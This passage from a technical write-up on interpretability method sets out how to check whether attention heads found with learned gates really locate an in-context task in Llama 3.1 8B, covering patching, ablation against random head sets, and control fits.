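| K (constant) | Task fails | No change | No change |

The patches show that K carries no information about the rule and that X acts through Y, but X might be copying from an earlier component rather than computing the rule. The researcher can check by patching the earlier components one at a time. If one of them restores the answer through X, X is another relay. If none does so alone, X may be where the evidence from several examples first comes together.

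The method also limits what a weight can show. The LTV and SITE change head outputs only at the last token, so they can't detect X if it works at an earlier position. They find places where the model can receive the task, and SITE's results with separate thirds of the layers suggest there are many such places. CHG could detect X at any position, but it would miss a multilayer perceptron that computes the rule.

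Nam and colleagues recommend using CHG for exploration, alongside patching. This is reasonable, since a few hundred candidate heads are much easier to investigate than every head in the model.

### A checking procedure

The following steps test whether a set of heads found with learned gates can be called the location of a task, with antonyms in Llama 3.1 8B as the example.

1. Divide the prompts into three parts. Use one to fit the gates, another to choose the penalty and cut-off, and the last for all the tests below. Include a template in the test prompts that the fit never used.
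2. Fit the gates with at least ten seeds, drawing a new sample of fitting prompts each time. Record how often each head stays open and how much the sets overlap. If every set contains a share $q$ of the heads, two random sets would have about $q/(2-q)$ of their union in common. That is 14% for sets of a quarter of the heads and 33% for sets of half.
3. Test sufficiency by keeping only the selected heads and ablating the rest. Do the same with 100 random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer. If the selected set is no better than a random one, it has only about a 1% chance of beating all 100.
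4. Test necessity by ablating the selected heads in the intact model, again in comparison with the random sets. Then hold those heads closed and fit the remaining gates from the start, to see whether another set can do the task.
5. Repeat the sufficiency and necessity tests with another replacement value. If the gates used zero, try each head's output on prompts for other tasks in the same format.
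6. Fit gates to a randomly initialised model with the same architecture, using the same penalty and number of steps. Also fit them to the trained model with random answers, which shows how much the gates can learn by themselves.

The comparisons with random sets need no training. Testing 101 sets for sufficiency and necessity, with two replacement values and 200 prompts, takes about 81,000 runs, less than half the number Todd and colleagues needed to compute the average indirect effect in GPT-J. Most of the remaining compute goes to the repeated fits.

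| Result | Conclusion it supports |
| --- | --- |
| The set is sufficient but not necessary | It is one way to do the task, and other heads can replace it |
| The set is necessary but not sufficient | It is part of a larger mechanism |
| Zeroing the set does harm, but outputs from other tasks do not | The model needs a constant from these heads, which show no sign of carrying the task |
| Sets differ between seeds, but their shared heads are sufficient | The differences are mostly noise, and the shared heads are the ones to report |
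| Gates do nearly as well on a random model or with random answers | The gates can produce the result themselves, so a low loss says little about location |
| The set passes every test | The model depends on these heads for the task, and patching can now test which of them work out the rule and which pass it on |
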